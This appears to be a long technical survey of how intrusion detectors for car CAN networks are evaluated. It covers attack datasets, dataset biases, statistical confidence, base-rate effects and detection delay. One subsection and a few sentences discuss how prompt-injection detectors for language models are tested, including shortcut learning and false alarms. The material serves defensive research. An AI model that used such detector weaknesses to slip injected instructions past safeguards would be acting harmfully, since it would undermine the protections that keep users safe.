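The word "attack" means three different things in these datasets. In a real attack, somebody interferes with messages on a working network while a computer records the traffic. In an edited attack, somebody adds, alters or deletes messages in a finished recording. In fully synthetic data, software generates both the attack and the normal traffic. Older work relied heavily on the last two. Verma and colleagues cite a survey of 17 papers on car detectors, in which only six tested a detector with real attacks on real traffic, eight used simulation and three did no tests on data.

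The Oak Ridge team built its ROAD dataset to improve on this. It holds about three and a half hours of traffic from one car made in the mid-2010s. Twelve recordings, about three hours in all, show normal driving, with some odd behaviour such as an open door or an unfastened seat belt. Another 33, about half an hour in all, contain attacks that the team carried out with the car running on the dynamometer. Of the 20 attack recordings that show what happened on the bus, three are floods of random messages, four show the car in the state that the acceleration flaw produced, and 13 target a chosen quantity. For example, the team sent four very different false wheel speeds, and the accelerator pedal stopped working. It also forced the speedometer to its maximum, set off the engine temperature warning, and switched the reversing lights on or off in the wrong gear.

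In those 13 targeted attacks, the team sent one forged message after each genuine one and changed only the necessary bits, so the attacks are much harder to notice than a flood. The other 13 recordings are copies of these with the genuine messages deleted to imitate a masquerade attack. Verma and colleagues argue that this is the best available substitute, because the car received all the remaining forged messages in that order and the team saw their effect on it. But the car was also receiving the genuine messages, so the copies record how it behaved in response to both.

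Gazdag, Ferenc and Buttyán (2023), in *CrySyS dataset of CAN traffic logs containing fabrication and masquerade attacks*, sought more variety in a different way. They recorded 26 drives in one car, 2 hours 34 minutes in total, in towns, on country roads and on motorways. The recordings contain 5.5 million messages with 18 identifiers, from which they extracted 78 separate quantities. They attacked two of these, vehicle speed and engine speed, in six ways: holding the value constant, replaying earlier values, adding a fixed amount, subtracting a fixed amount, making the value drift slowly up, and making it drift slowly down. They applied each method as a fabrication and as a masquerade attack, to one quantity or both at once, and for two durations. That makes 2 × 6 × 2 × 2 = 48 versions of each drive, or 1,248 attacked recordings in total.

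For the fabrication attacks, Gazdag and colleagues replayed the recorded drives over a small physical network in the laboratory while another device sent forged messages, so the timing is real. For the masquerade attacks, they changed the contents of messages in the recordings. They had checked beforehand that false values for both quantities affected the car's dashboard. Neither method lets the rest of the car respond. If a forged speed would make the gearbox change down, the gearbox data in the recording still stays the same, and a detector may pick up a contradiction that a real attack would not have produced.

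| Dataset | Normal traffic from | Fabrication attacks | Masquerade attacks |
|---|---|---|---|
| Survival Analysis (2018) | Three cars | Real | None |
| Car-Hacking (2018) | One car | Real | None |
| SynCAN (Bosch, 2019) | Software | Synthetic | Synthetic |
| Automotive CAN Bus Intrusion v2 (Eindhoven, 2019) | Two cars and a test bench | Mostly edited | Edited |
| ROAD (Oak Ridge, 2020) | One car | Real | Edited from real attacks |
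| CrySyS (Budapest, 2023) | One car | Real forgeries on a bench replaying drives | Edited |

None of these datasets contains a real masquerade attack, even though Miller and Valasek had carried one out on the Jeep. Verma and colleagues attribute this to the separation between the people who break into cars and the people who build detectors. *Phantom of the Masquerade*, from November 2026, still tests its detector on ROAD's 13 edited recordings and takes its normal traffic from a single drive on the dynamometer. *CANMentor*, from the same month, also uses the edited recordings but leaves out the acceleration attacks because their labels are not public.

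### What a clean result on 33 attacks proves

Suppose a detector catches all 33 attacks in ROAD. If its true miss rate is *p* and the attacks are independent, the chance of catching all of them is (1 − *p*)³³. The highest miss rate that is still reasonably compatible with the result is the one that makes this chance 5 percent:

$$(1-p)^{33} = 0.05 \quad\Rightarrow\quad p = 1 - 0.05^{1/33} = 1 - 0.913 \approx 0.087$$

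With 95 percent confidence, then, the detector misses at most about 9 percent of such attacks, which is far from showing that it misses none.

The calculation is standard in medicine, where doctors test a new treatment on few patients and hope for no serious side effects. Carter and Woolson (2004) derive the general form, 1 − α^(1/*n*), in *Statistical design considerations for pilot studies transitioning therapies*, where *n* is the number of cases and α is the accepted chance of error. They warn against calling a treatment harmless just because nobody in a small trial was harmed. In *Probability of adverse events that have not yet occurred*, Eypasch, Lefering and colleagues (1995) gave surgeons a shortcut for more than 30 cases, 3/*n*, which gives 9.1 percent for 33 attacks.

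The formula also gives the number of attacks a carmaker needs for testing. To show with 95 percent confidence that a detector misses no more than 1 percent of attacks, the detector would have to catch 299 independent attacks in a row. For 0.1 percent, it would have to catch 2,995.

ROAD's 33 attacks are not independent, though. Thirteen are edited copies of 13 others, with the same car, journey and forged values. A detector that recognises an impossible speedometer reading in one recording will very likely recognise it in the copy. A tester also learns little more from the three repetitions of the speedometer attack than from one of them. The right number of attacks to put into the formula depends on what the tester wants to know.

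| What counts as one test | Number in ROAD | Highest miss rate compatible with no misses |
|---|---|---|
| A recording | 33 | 8.7% |
| A recording that is not an edited copy | 20 | 13.9% |
| A kind of attack | 7 | 34.8% |
| A vehicle | 1 | 95% |

The last row instead concerns the share of vehicles on which the detector might fail, and one success on one car rules out very little. Counting this way is crude, because cars resemble each other and engineers know something about why a detector works. But it is much more tempting to make the opposite mistake and treat every attack frame as independent. Hossain and Moriano's test contained 14,899 attack frames, all from a handful of attacks on one car. If a detector caught them all, that assumption would give a miss rate below 0.02 percent.

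Editing doesn't solve this problem. A detector that caught all 1,248 CrySyS attacks would seem to have a miss rate below 0.24 percent, but that limit rises to 11 percent if we count only the 26 drives, and to 39 percent if we count only the six ways of altering a value. Data from more vehicles would help more than more edited versions of the same drives. *Multi-Stage Knowledge-Distilled VGAE and GAT for Robust Controller-Area-Network Intrusion Detection* (2025) describes can-train-and-test, a larger dataset with more than 192 million samples from four vehicles by two manufacturers and nine attack scenarios. The dataset includes separate tests on vehicles and attacks absent from the training data, but the paper reports results only for known vehicles and known attacks.

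Recordings of normal traffic are limited too. By the same reasoning, a detector that raised no false alarms in all 2 hours 34 minutes of CrySyS driving could still have a true rate as high as 3/2.56, or about 1.2 false alarms an hour. A driver who commutes for an hour a day could then get about one a day.

### Drones, robots and models that read text

Attacks on models that follow written instructions are easy to collect because each attack is a piece of text. A tester can run it without a vehicle or knowledge of a secret message format, and a failed experiment breaks nothing. Tests of prompt injection defences can therefore include thousands of attacks.

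These numbers need the same caution as the 1,248 edited drives. For the 15,000 attacks that failed against code checking a model's replies, the formula would give a failure rate below 0.02 percent, but a single program generated them all. A different attacker might find an attack that this program would never have tried. With language models, attacks are plentiful but a variety of attackers is scarce.

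As with cars, more realistic tests of attacks on robots and drones cost more. Burbano's team printed its signs only for a small robot car, most studies of sensor attacks include no real-world test, and few researchers have attacked a robot's memory or its communication with other robots. A defender training a detector for a drone or a household robot therefore has fewer real recordings to start from than a carmaker has, though the text-based part of the problem is easier to practise on.

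### Simulation and digital twins

Hamad and Steinhorst argue that the best way to get attack data might be to stop using real vehicles. They recommend simulation and digital twins, which are detailed software models of a particular machine. In a simulator, a team can let the attack run until the car crashes, record what each part does, and repeat the attack in rain, at another speed or with a different braking system. Unlike an edited recording, a simulation can also include the gearbox's response to the forged speed.

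Hamad and Steinhorst find that some existing simulation tools cover only particular sensors, learned models or communication links, and that few allow sophisticated attacks across all the sensors. They also call the validation of simulated data a significant unsolved challenge. Miller and Valasek's two cars, a Prius and a Jeep, show why validation is hard. A programmer who had studied the Prius might well write a simulated brake system that acts on false messages even when they conflict with genuine ones. The simulator would then produce thousands of successful attacks that a Jeep would have defeated by turning collision prevention off, and a detector trained on this data would learn to look for them. Nobody could find the error by examining the simulated data, because the data would be internally consistent.

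Engineers can reduce this risk by connecting real control units to a simulated vehicle, which is called hardware-in-the-loop testing. The brake unit then reacts as it would in the car, although the road and the other units are still simulated. *AI-Enabled Hardware-in-the-Loop Validation for Automotive Cybersecurity*, a review from September 2026, cautions that public datasets differ in whether anybody physically carried out the attacks, and that a good result on one dataset need not hold for another vehicle or network. The most convincing check would be to reproduce some real attacks, such as ROAD's 20 unedited recordings, and compare the simulated traffic with the recorded traffic. A match would be evidence that the simulator is accurate for those attacks on that car, but much weaker evidence that it is accurate for a masquerade attack, because there is no public recording of one to compare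 with.

### Generating attacks from recordings

Editing recorded traffic takes less work than simulation and needs no model of the car. Gazdag and colleagues published their software so that others can create further attacks from the same drives. Generated attacks can also be subtler than live ones. *Assessing the Resilience of Automotive Intrusion Detection Systems to Adversarial Manipulation* (2025) uses both kinds and describes the live attacks in the Car-Hacking data as less complex because the people who ran them had to keep safety in mind. Its more complex attacks had to be synthetic, and were inserted into normal traffic from an Alfa Romeo Giulia.

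Nobody knows whether an attack made by editing a file would have any effect. A real brake unit might ignore a forged value that jumps too far, or the attacker's message might reach it too late. Verma and colleagues add that editing misses the small timing irregularities of a real intrusion, in which each extra message on the bus can delay others. This matters less for a masquerade attack, whose messages arrive at the usual rate, but silencing the genuine sender may leave traces of its own that an edited file lacks. A detector could therefore do better or worse on the edited file than on the real attack, and it is impossible to tell which from the edited file alone.

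A generator also produces only the attacks its author thought of. CrySyS has six ways of altering a value, and a detector trained on all of them may learn to recognize only those six. Testers can partly check this by leaving one out of the training data and measuring how well the detector handles it. But the same people devised all six, so the omitted one is probably more like the others than an attacker's method would be.

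### Sharing incidents

Only sharing data would provide examples of attacks by people who mean harm. A carmaker sees a small part of what happens on the roads, and a common collection would add evidence from other vehicles, which the table above shows to be the scarcest kind. Early forms of such a system exist. Hamad and Steinhorst describe security operations centres, where experts analyse incidents that many vehicles report, and they read the incident-response part of ISO/SAE 21434 as requiring vehicles to share information about the vulnerability behind an incident. The centres need a stable connection, which an attack may cut, and they have to handle a large volume of data. A public catalogue such as ATLAS has neither problem, but it contains written descriptions of attacks, which a detector can't train on.

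The secrecy that made the data scarce also makes it hard for competing firms to share it. A firm could scramble its recordings as the Oak Ridge team did, but this would remove details that some detectors need. The firm would also have to convert its recordings into a format the others could read.

An incident database contains only the attacks that somebody noticed. If there are 100 attacks on a fleet and the detectors catch 60, the database may hold those 60, and the same detectors would score 100 percent on it. To find some of the other 40, investigators would need other methods, such as examining cars after unexplained crashes or thefts. Some labels would also be doubtful. Gazdag and colleagues point out that silencing a control unit looks much like a fault in the unit, so an investigator who finds that the brake messages stopped for two seconds may not be able to tell whether an attacker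 or a loose connector was the cause.

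## How biased datasets inflate detector scores

Existing recordings can also be misleading. A detector learns whatever separates attacks from normal traffic in its training data, and sometimes that difference is an artifact of how the recording was made. The detector then scores well on test data with the same artifact but may fail in a real car.

### Accidents of the recording

Verma and colleagues searched the public CAN datasets for such accidents. In Car-Hacking, apparently the most widely used, the normal traffic comes from about 500 seconds of driving. Each of the four attack recordings contains 300 bursts of forged messages, three to five seconds long. The team decoded the car's signals and found that nobody had been driving during the attacks.

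A detector that raises an alarm whenever the car stands still, and checks nothing else, could get a respectable score on this data. In the flooding recording, the car is parked during the attack bursts, which last about 1,200 seconds in total, and during the pauses between them, which last about 1,130. The detector flags all of that time and none of the 500 seconds of driving. Counted by the second, its F1 is 2 × 1,200 / (2 × 1,200 + 1,130), or 0.68, although it has learned nothing about attacks. A serious detector could gain part of its score the same way. The same bias can also lower a detector's score, because an anomaly detector trained on the driving may flag genuine messages in the pauses if it has never seen a parked car.

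In the same recordings, all messages stop soon after the last burst, for about 22 seconds in one recording and about 3,000 seconds in the other three, probably because the idle car's network went into standby. Verma and colleagues suggest cutting each recording just before the silence, but the remaining data would still come from an idle car, not one being driven.

The labels in OTIDS, an older dataset from a Kia Soul, are doubtful. According to its documentation, two attacks start at about 250 seconds, but Verma and colleagues found signs of attack from the beginning. If a detector correctly flagged a forged message in the first 250 seconds, the detection would be marked as a false alarm, and a detector trained on those seconds would learn to treat forged messages as normal.

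ROAD avoids the parked-car problem. All its attacks were recorded on a dynamometer, but so were 10 of its 12 normal recordings, so a detector can't separate the two by detecting the rollers. The way researchers split a dataset can still inflate scores. Hossain and Moriano pooled 1.55 million ROAD frames, shuffled them, and used 70 percent for training and 30 percent for testing, so frames from the same few seconds of an attack ended up in both sets. In the wheel-speed attack, the false values fill all eight content bytes, so a detector could catch the forged frames in the test set by memorising those in the training set. The decision tree's F1 for this attack was 1.000, but it missed 4,590 of 10,605 forged frames in the attack that turns the reversing lights off, which changes a single bit.

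### Scores for data with few attacks

Koltai and colleagues compared detectors using two measures besides F1. Balanced accuracy is the average of the detection rate and the share of normal events that the detector passes:

$$\text{bACC} = \frac{1}{2}\left(\frac{TP}{TP+FN} + \frac{TN}{TN+FP}\right)$$

*TN* is the number of normal events the detector passes, and the other terms mean the same as in F1. Hossain and Moriano's decision tree caught 88.8 percent of attack frames and passed 99.8 percent of normal ones, so its balanced accuracy is 94.3 percent. A detector that flags every event, or none, gets 50 percent.

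The Matthews correlation coefficient uses all four counts in a single fraction:

$$\text{MCC} = \frac{TP \times TN - FN \times FP}{\sqrt{\text{attacks} \times \text{normal events} \times \text{events flagged} \times \text{events passed}}}$$

The score ranges from −1, when every answer is wrong, to 1, when every answer is right, and guessing gives 0. The decision tree gets 0.908 and the neural network 0.845.

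F1 leaves out true negatives (*TN*), so it can make a worthless detector look good when attacks are common in the test. If two thirds of the test items are attacks, a detector that flags everything has an F1 of 0.80 but a balanced accuracy of 50 percent and a Matthews coefficient of zero.

### Five detectors on seven datasets

Researchers have rarely put in-vehicle detectors through the same test. Liu and colleagues note in their survey of vehicle detectors that earlier surveys described detectors without re-running them. Koltai and colleagues rebuilt five detectors of different kinds and ran them on seven public datasets.

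FlowNGram learns which sequences of message identifiers are normal and flags unfamiliar ones. MBA-OCSVM draws a boundary around normal traffic, using features such as how often each identifier appears, and flags whatever falls outside. AssocRules learns which vehicle states usually occur together. CANShield and CANet are neural networks that learn to reconstruct normal values of decoded quantities such as speed, and they flag large reconstruction errors as signs of attack.

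All five detectors were trained only on normal traffic, mostly with their published or default settings. The first three were tested on added messages, and CANShield and CANet were tested on altered ones. The table shows the Matthews coefficient multiplied by 100.

| Dataset | AssocRules | FlowNGram | MBA-OCSVM | CANShield | CANet |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| OTIDS | 0.00 | 0.00 | 77.59 | – | – |
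| Eindhoven, Opel Astra | 0.24 | 19.18 | 80.80 | – | – |
| Eindhoven, Renault Clio | 88.43 | 22.02 | 85.34 | – | – |
| Eindhoven, test bench | 45.27 | 26.30 | 80.64 | – | – |
| Car-Hacking | 97.90 | 46.94 | 96.28 | – | – |
| DAGA (Volvo V40) | 56.24 | 99.58 | 10.05 | – | – |
| CrySyS | 96.69 | 89.08 | 94.43 | 11.78 | 26.96 |
| ROAD | 26.96 | 11.61 | 93.28 | 50.15 | 17.18 |
| SynCAN (synthetic) | – | – | – | 83.68 | 85.92 |

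Each detector did well on the data its designers had used. FlowNGram's balanced accuracy was 99.81 percent on DAGA, the dataset released with it, but 55.60 percent on ROAD, which is close to guessing. CANet's Matthews score fell from 85.92 on the synthetic SynCAN dataset to 17.18 on ROAD. Koltai and colleagues suspect that SynCAN is too uniform, because it has only a few signals that behave alike, while a real car has many that behave differently.

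The ranking also changes with the dataset. Among the first three detectors, FlowNGram is far ahead on DAGA but last on ROAD. MBA-OCSVM held up best, with a Matthews score above 77 on every dataset except DAGA. On DAGA its F1 was 97.82 percent but its Matthews score was 10.05, as you would expect from a detector that flags nearly everything in a test made up almost entirely of attacks.

Some of these drops must come from harder attacks rather than biased data. For example, ROAD's forged messages disturb the traffic much less than a flood does. The Eindhoven data allows a cleaner comparison because it contains identical attacks on an Opel Astra and a Renault Clio. AssocRules scored 88.43 on the Clio and 0.24 on the Astra, so this difference must come from the cars' normal traffic.

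Better tuning might narrow the gaps. Koltai and colleagues deliberately did little of it, because a carmaker would struggle to deploy a detector that needed extensive adjustment for every car model. They did try several settings for CANShield and CANet on ROAD and CrySyS, and reported only minor gains. That is fair for CANet, whose F1 never rose above 9 percent in the search. CANShield's Matthews score on ROAD ranged from 54.5 to 68.1 depending on the settings, which is more than minor, though its best result was still well below its score on synthetic data. They didn't report a similar search for the other three detectors, so tuning might still narrow the gaps for FlowNGram and AssocRules.

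Published scores can also be wrong for simpler reasons. Koltai and colleagues had planned to include SAIDuCANT, a timing-based detector from 2020, but its paper's results table appeared to have swapped the number of attacks caught with the number of normal messages passed. Its developers confirmed the inconsistency, but by then many others had cited the paper. The same swap in the results for Hossain and Moriano's neural network, which caught 11,118 attacks and passed 450,170 normal frames, would raise its detection rate from 74.6 to 99.2 percent.

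### The same faults in other security data

In 2010, Robin Sommer and Vern Paxson had already warned in *Outside the Closed World* that machine learning is better at recognising things similar to known examples than at finding new attacks. They added that designing a sound evaluation is often harder than designing the detector.

A decade later, Arp, Quiring and colleagues (2020), in *Dos and Don'ts of Machine Learning in Computer Security*, examined 30 papers from leading security conferences for ten common pitfalls. Every paper had at least three. A fifth of them had artefacts in the data that a model could use as a shortcut. In their example, if most of the attacks in a detector's training data came from one region of a network, the detector may learn that region's addresses and nothing about attacks. Another pitfall is choosing the alarm threshold using the test data, which a real operator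 can't do. Koltai and colleagues chose their thresholds this way, so their scores are probably somewhat inflated.

Such faults can go unnoticed even in a popular dataset like CICIDS2017, which has more than 2.8 million records of simulated office network traffic. In *Troubleshooting an Intrusion Detection Dataset*, Engelen, Rimmer and Joosen (2021) checked how it was built. Each record summarises one connection between two computers. A connection ends when both sides have signalled that they have finished, but the software that created the records closed the record at the first signal and put the leftover packets in a new record with the same label. These meaningless fragments made up 25.9 percent of the dataset.

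The labels were also flawed, because the makers marked any traffic between the attacker's and the victim's machines during the attack period as an attack, even if nothing harmful passed between them. After the team excluded connections in which the attacker sent no data, only 27 of the 652 recorded cross-site scripting attacks (which plant hostile code in web pages) remained. In the "bot" category, where infected computers contact their controller, two out of three attempts had failed. A classifier trained on the original data had learned to recognise failed connections instead of bots.

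Engelen and colleagues repaired or relabelled more than a fifth of the records and retrained the same type of classifier. The overall F1 stayed at 0.99 because easy categories dominate the data, but the F1 for bots rose from 0.60 to 0.99, and for password guessing on websites from 0.77 to 0.95. Errors in a dataset therefore don't always inflate a detector's scores. When the team removed only the fragments, however, the bot score fell from 0.60 to 0.53, which suggests that the fragments had been easier to classify than real attacks.

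*Errors in the CICIDS2017 dataset and the significant differences in detection performances* reports further flaws in the labels and traffic capture. Liu, Engelen and colleagues (2022) extended the review to the dataset's 2018 successor in *Error Prevalence in NIDS datasets*.

### Prompt-injection detectors on unfamiliar text

A car that reads road signs might use a detector that looks for hostile instructions in text. Examples of such attacks are plentiful, but even a large collection can be biased. *When Benchmarks Lie* (2026) trained detectors on 18 datasets of attacks and harmless prompts. The detectors' input was the numbers that four language models compute internally. The usual test splits each dataset's prompts between training and testing. In the stricter version, the detector is trained on 17 datasets and tested on the remaining one.

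The study measured performance by AUC, the chance that a randomly chosen attack gets a higher score than a randomly chosen harmless prompt. The usual test gave an AUC 8.0 to 16.5 points higher than the strict one. A separate classifier correctly identified the dataset a prompt came from 96.6 percent of the time. If one dataset contains only attacks, a detector can take a shortcut and label its prompts correctly just by recognising the dataset's style. Between 28 and 44 percent of the detectors' most important features were shortcuts of this kind.

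False alarms on unfamiliar text can be just as bad. *PIDS-Bench* (2026) describes a detector with an F1 above 0.98 on held-out data that still blocked about a third of a set of harmless inputs on security topics. A similar detector in a car might block a genuine sign reading "ignore lane markings" because it resembles an attack. *Prompt Injection Detection is Regime-Dependent* (2026) tests for this weakness by mixing attacks with harmless prompts that contain attack-like wording. *Confidently Wrong* (2026) runs the same kind of test on released detectors, including Meta's Prompt-Guard.

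Detectors are sometimes tested on data they were trained on. *Passing the Test You Trained On* (2026) directly measured how much the detectors' training and test data overlapped. It limits its findings to defences that try to recognise an injection, which excludes systems that keep untrusted text away from the planner.

### When nearly every message is genuine

A detector can have an excellent score on a fair dataset and still raise mostly false alarms, because attacks are far rarer on the road than in a test. Axelsson (1999), in *The Base-Rate Fallacy and its Implications for the Difficulty of Intrusion Detection*, worked this out for office computers. If *I* is an intrusion and *A* an alarm, Bayes' theorem gives the share of alarms that are true:

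$$P(I \mid A) = \frac{P(I)\,P(A \mid I)}{P(I)\,P(A \mid I) + P(\neg I)\,P(A \mid \neg I)}$$

*P*(*A* | *I*) is the detection rate and *P*(*A* | ¬*I*) is the false-alarm rate. Axelsson assumed a million log records a day, of which 20 came from intrusions. With a perfect detection rate and one false alarm per 100,000 records, 66 percent of alarms would be true. Lowering the detection rate to 70 percent reduces that share only to 58 percent. Keeping detection perfect but raising the false-alarm rate to one in 1,000 reduces it to about 2 percent.

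Suppose the example car's bus carries 2,000 messages a second, or 7.2 million an hour, and the detector wrongly flags 0.1 percent of normal messages. It then raises 7,200 false alarms an hour. If the hour also contains 100 forged messages and the detector catches 99 of them, about 1.4 percent of its 7,299 alarms are correct.

The same arithmetic changes how Hossain and Moriano's results should be read. Attacks made up 3.2 percent of their test frames, and 93.4 percent of the decision tree's alarms were true. In the hour described above, the tree would catch about 89 of the 100 forged messages and raise about 15,000 false alarms, so 0.6 percent of its alarms would be true. Its balanced accuracy would still be 94.3 percent, because its detection and false-alarm rates would not change, but its Matthews coefficient would fall from 0.91 to about 0.07. A Matthews coefficient therefore means little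 unless the tester also reports the share of attacks in the data.

Grouping messages can help a great deal, depending on the rule for raising an alarm. Suppose the detector judges each second as a whole, and all 100 forged messages arrive within one second. If a single flagged message is enough to raise an alarm, the chance of a false alarm in an ordinary second is 1 − 0.999²⁰⁰⁰, or 86 percent. The driver then gets about 3,100 false alarms an hour and one true one, so a smaller share of the alarms are true than before.

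If the rule requires ten flagged messages in the same second, an ordinary second, which averages two flagged messages, has about a 0.005 percent chance of triggering a false alarm. That is about one false alarm every six hours, and the attack still sets off the alarm easily. With one attack an hour, about 86 percent of alarms would be true.

But that figure is too optimistic because it assumes that false alarms are independent. An unusual event, such as a door opening while the car is moving, could set off many at once. If the 7,200 false alarms came in bursts of 20, all 360 bursts would pass the threshold and only 0.3 percent of alarms would be true. An attacker who sent two forged messages a second for 50 seconds would also probably stay under the threshold. The assumed rate of one attack an hour is unrealistically high too. If a car were attacked once in every 10,000 hours of driving,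 even the detector with one false alarm every six hours would raise about 1,700 false alarms for each true one.

Grouping messages into windows also affects published scores. Koltai and colleagues used one-second windows, which held about 1,600 messages on average, and counted a window as an attack if it contained at least one malicious message. They caution that judging whole windows can make a detector look better than it is. In DAGA, no normal windows remain if they are longer than a second.

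### Forged messages with small changes

All the scores so far come from attacks that were not designed to avoid detection. Hossain and Moriano also tested five detectors on ROAD frames that they had altered to mislead them. They kept the identifier and length the same and changed each of the eight content bytes by at most 1 or 5 steps out of 255. They calculated the changes from a neural network's gradients, then tested four detectors built from decision trees on the same altered frames.

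The table shows the results for the attack that switches the reversing lights on, with the strongest method and changes of up to 5 steps. Extra trees combines the votes of many randomised decision trees.

| Detector | Forged frames missed, unaltered | Forged frames missed, altered | Normal frames flagged, unaltered | Normal frames flagged, altered |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Decision tree | 1.8% | 95.0% | 0.4% | 1.4% |
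| Extra trees | 1.8% | 50.3% | 0.4% | 0.3% |
| Neural network | 11.0% | 45.5% | 0.1% | 0.4% |

Changes of only 1 step made the decision tree miss 58.8 percent of the altered frames. Extra trees resisted best overall, but missed almost every altered frame in the attack that switches the reversing lights off. The neural network missed all the forged frames in the engine temperature attack, both before and after they were altered. Its overall detection rate of 74.6 percent does not show this failure.

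These figures may exaggerate the danger. Hossain and Moriano don't claim that an altered frame would still have its intended effect in the car. The reversing lights depend on one bit, so a small change to the byte containing it might undo the attack, and passing the frame would then be correct. Hossain and Moriano also assumed an attacker with full knowledge of the neural network.

They conclude that the detectors are robust against false alarms, since altering normal frames rarely made a detector flag them. But if an attacker could alter all the traffic, a 1.4 percent rate at 2,000 messages a second would mean 28 false alarms a second.

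### Practices that reduce the bias

The most direct remedy is to test on whole datasets, vehicles or recordings that were kept out of training. *When Benchmarks Lie* did this for prompts and got lower scores, which are presumably closer to what a user would see, although nobody has compared them with a detector's performance in use. For cars, Koltai and colleagues retrained on each dataset, which shows whether a design still works on a new car after retraining, but not how well a trained detector works when moved to another car. The unseen-vehicle tests in can-train-and-test could measure that.

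Reporting results separately for each kind of attack takes almost no extra work, and it has already revealed failures that don't show up in an average. Koltai and colleagues sorted the added-message attacks into seven families. The best F1 scores for AssocRules, FlowNGram and MBA-OCSVM were 86.1, 40.7 and 94.2 percent against floods of messages, but 13.5, 3.9 and 6.2 percent when the attacker silenced a control unit.

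Arp and colleagues recommend comparing every new detector with a simple one. If a rule about the time between messages does as well as a neural network, the test attacks were too easy or the network is unnecessary. Verma and colleagues cite a survey of 65 papers on detecting anomalies in connected vehicles, only four of which compared their method with a baseline. They also criticise their own earlier work for testing detectors on unsuitable attacks. Arp and colleagues consider it enough to choose thresholds on data that plays no part in the final test.

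Researchers can also check which features a detector relies on. Engelen and colleagues found the failed-connection shortcut this way, and after the repair the classifier for one type of attack began to use the time between packets, which a human analyst would also look at. This works only if someone recognises that a feature is irrelevant, which is easy for a parked car but much harder for one of thousands of numbers inside a neural network. *Research Methodologies for Cybersecurity in Enterprise Environments* (2026) advises researchers to read Arp's list before designing an experiment, and says this is a better use of a week than more tuning.

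Researchers can repair a dataset if its raw recordings were kept, as they were for CICIDS2017. They cannot repair the Car-Hacking dataset this way because it has no recording of a moving car under attack. The alternative is to make new recordings, as Verma and colleagues did.

Researchers have tested detectors least against attackers who know how the detectors work. Koltai and colleagues left such attackers out of their comparison and call this an open problem. A fair test would let the attacker adjust the forged messages after each alarm, then check whether the adjusted messages still affect a real car.

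## How much time a detector has

A detector that catches every attack still can't prevent a crash if its alarm comes too late. Suppose the example car is now on a motorway at 30 metres per second (108 km/h), with the stationary van again in its lane. The car travels three metres in each tenth of a second before the brakes take hold.

### The budget at 30 metres a second

If the car brakes at 8 metres per second squared, which is hard but possible on a dry road, it needs 30²/(2 × 8) = 56 metres to stop. If it can first detect the van from 100 metres away, it has 44 metres, or 1.46 seconds, for everything that comes before braking.

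| Step | Time | Distance |
|---|---|---|
| Waiting for the next camera frame | 0.033 s | 1.0 m |
| Perception | 0.041 s | 1.2 m |
| Planning and decision | 0.1 s | 3.0 m |
| Brake pressure building up | 0.2 s | 6.0 m |
| Left over for gathering evidence | 1.08 s | 32.5 m |
| Braking | 3.75 s | 56.3 m |

The perception figure comes from *TrackShield* (Gu, Singh-Smith and colleagues, 2026), which timed object detection and tracking on a Jetson AGX Orin, an Nvidia computer for vehicles and robots. For 99 percent of ordinary frames, this took no more than 41.4 milliseconds. The frame time is for a camera that takes 30 pictures a second, and the planning and brake figures are plausible assumptions.

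The 1.08 seconds shrinks quickly in worse conditions. If the car first detects the van at 80 metres, 0.42 seconds remain to gather evidence, and at 70 metres only 0.08 seconds. On a wet road that allows 5 metres per second squared, braking alone takes 90 metres. The other steps take more than the remaining 10 metres, so the car hits the van even if the detector needs no time.

A detector's computation takes little time compared with waiting for data. TrackShield, which watches the tracking software for signs of attack, adds between 0.99 and 1.20 milliseconds per frame, during which the car travels about four centimetres. Koltai and colleagues used one-second windows for car network traffic, so an attack that begins just after a window opens can't raise an alarm until the window closes, by which time the car has travelled 30 metres.

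### Why evidence takes time to arrive

Suppose a detector compares a car's measured deceleration with the deceleration its planner requested, 100 times a second. In normal driving, the difference averages zero, with a standard deviation of one unit. During an attack, it averages one unit. A single difference of 1.5 units is weak evidence of an attack, because about 7 percent of normal readings, or seven a second, are at least that high. The detector therefore has to combine evidence from many readings.

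The CUSUM test (short for "cumulative sum"), which the statistician E. S. Page devised, does this in three steps. It first gives each reading *x<sub>k</sub>* a score, the logarithm of how much more likely the reading is under attack than in normal driving:

$$\ell_k = \ln \frac{f_1(x_k)}{f_0(x_k)}$$

Here *f*₁ and *f*₀ are the probability densities of a reading with and without an attack. In the example the score works out at *x<sub>k</sub>* − 0.5. The test then adds the score to a running total, but never lets the total fall below zero:

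$$S_k = \max(0,\ S_{k-1} + \ell_k)$$

The detector raises an alarm when its running total of scores reaches a threshold *h*. Subtracting 0.5 from readings of 0.2, −0.4, 1.5, 0.9 and 2.1 gives scores of −0.3, −0.9, 1.0, 0.4 and 1.6. The total is never allowed to fall below zero, so it goes 0, 0, 1.0, 1.4, 3.0. Without that floor, a long quiet drive would build up a large negative total, which an attack would have to cancel before the alarm could go off.

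The threshold sets the false-alarm rate. According to *Window-Limited CUSUM for Sequential Change Detection* (2022), a threshold of ln γ guarantees an average of at least γ readings between false alarms. A threshold of ln 1,000,000 ≈ 13.8 therefore guarantees an average of at least a million readings between false alarms, which is 2 hours 47 minutes at this sampling rate.

How fast the total climbs during an attack depends on the average score per reading. This average is the Kullback-Leibler divergence, *D*. It measures how much evidence of the attack one reading supplies on average, in units called nats. One nat means that the reading is about 2.7 times as likely under attack as in normal driving. Dividing the height of the threshold by the speed of the climb gives the approximate delay in readings:

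$$\text{delay} \approx \frac{\ln \gamma}{D}$$

Gary Lorden proved in 1971 that this is also the approximate minimum. When false alarms are rare, no test with the same false-alarm rate can have a substantially shorter average delay in the worst case, as *Beyond boundaries* (2024), a review of Lorden's work, explains. For one false alarm per million readings, the delays are:

| Evidence per reading | Average shift in the readings | Readings needed | Time | Distance at 30 m/s |
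|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 nats | 1 standard deviation | 28 | 0.28 s | 8 m |
| 0.1 nats | 0.45 standard deviations | 138 | 1.4 s | 41 m |
| 0.01 nats | 0.14 standard deviations | 1,382 | 13.8 s | 414 m |

Only the first delay fits into the 1.08 seconds. A computer ten times as fast would not shorten the delays in the table, since 28 readings at 10-millisecond intervals still take 0.28 seconds to arrive. Sampling more often helps only if the extra readings contain new information, and two readings a millisecond apart mostly repeat each other. A second, independent signal helps much more. If the wheel speeds also supplied 0.5 nats per reading, the total would climb twice as fast and the delay would halve.

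Making false alarms much rarer adds little delay when each reading is informative, because the delay grows only with the logarithm of the average interval between false alarms. Reducing them a thousandfold, to one per billion readings, raises the threshold from 13.8 to 20.7 and the delay from 0.28 to 0.41 seconds, which adds four metres of travel. At 0.01 nats per reading, the same reduction adds seven seconds.

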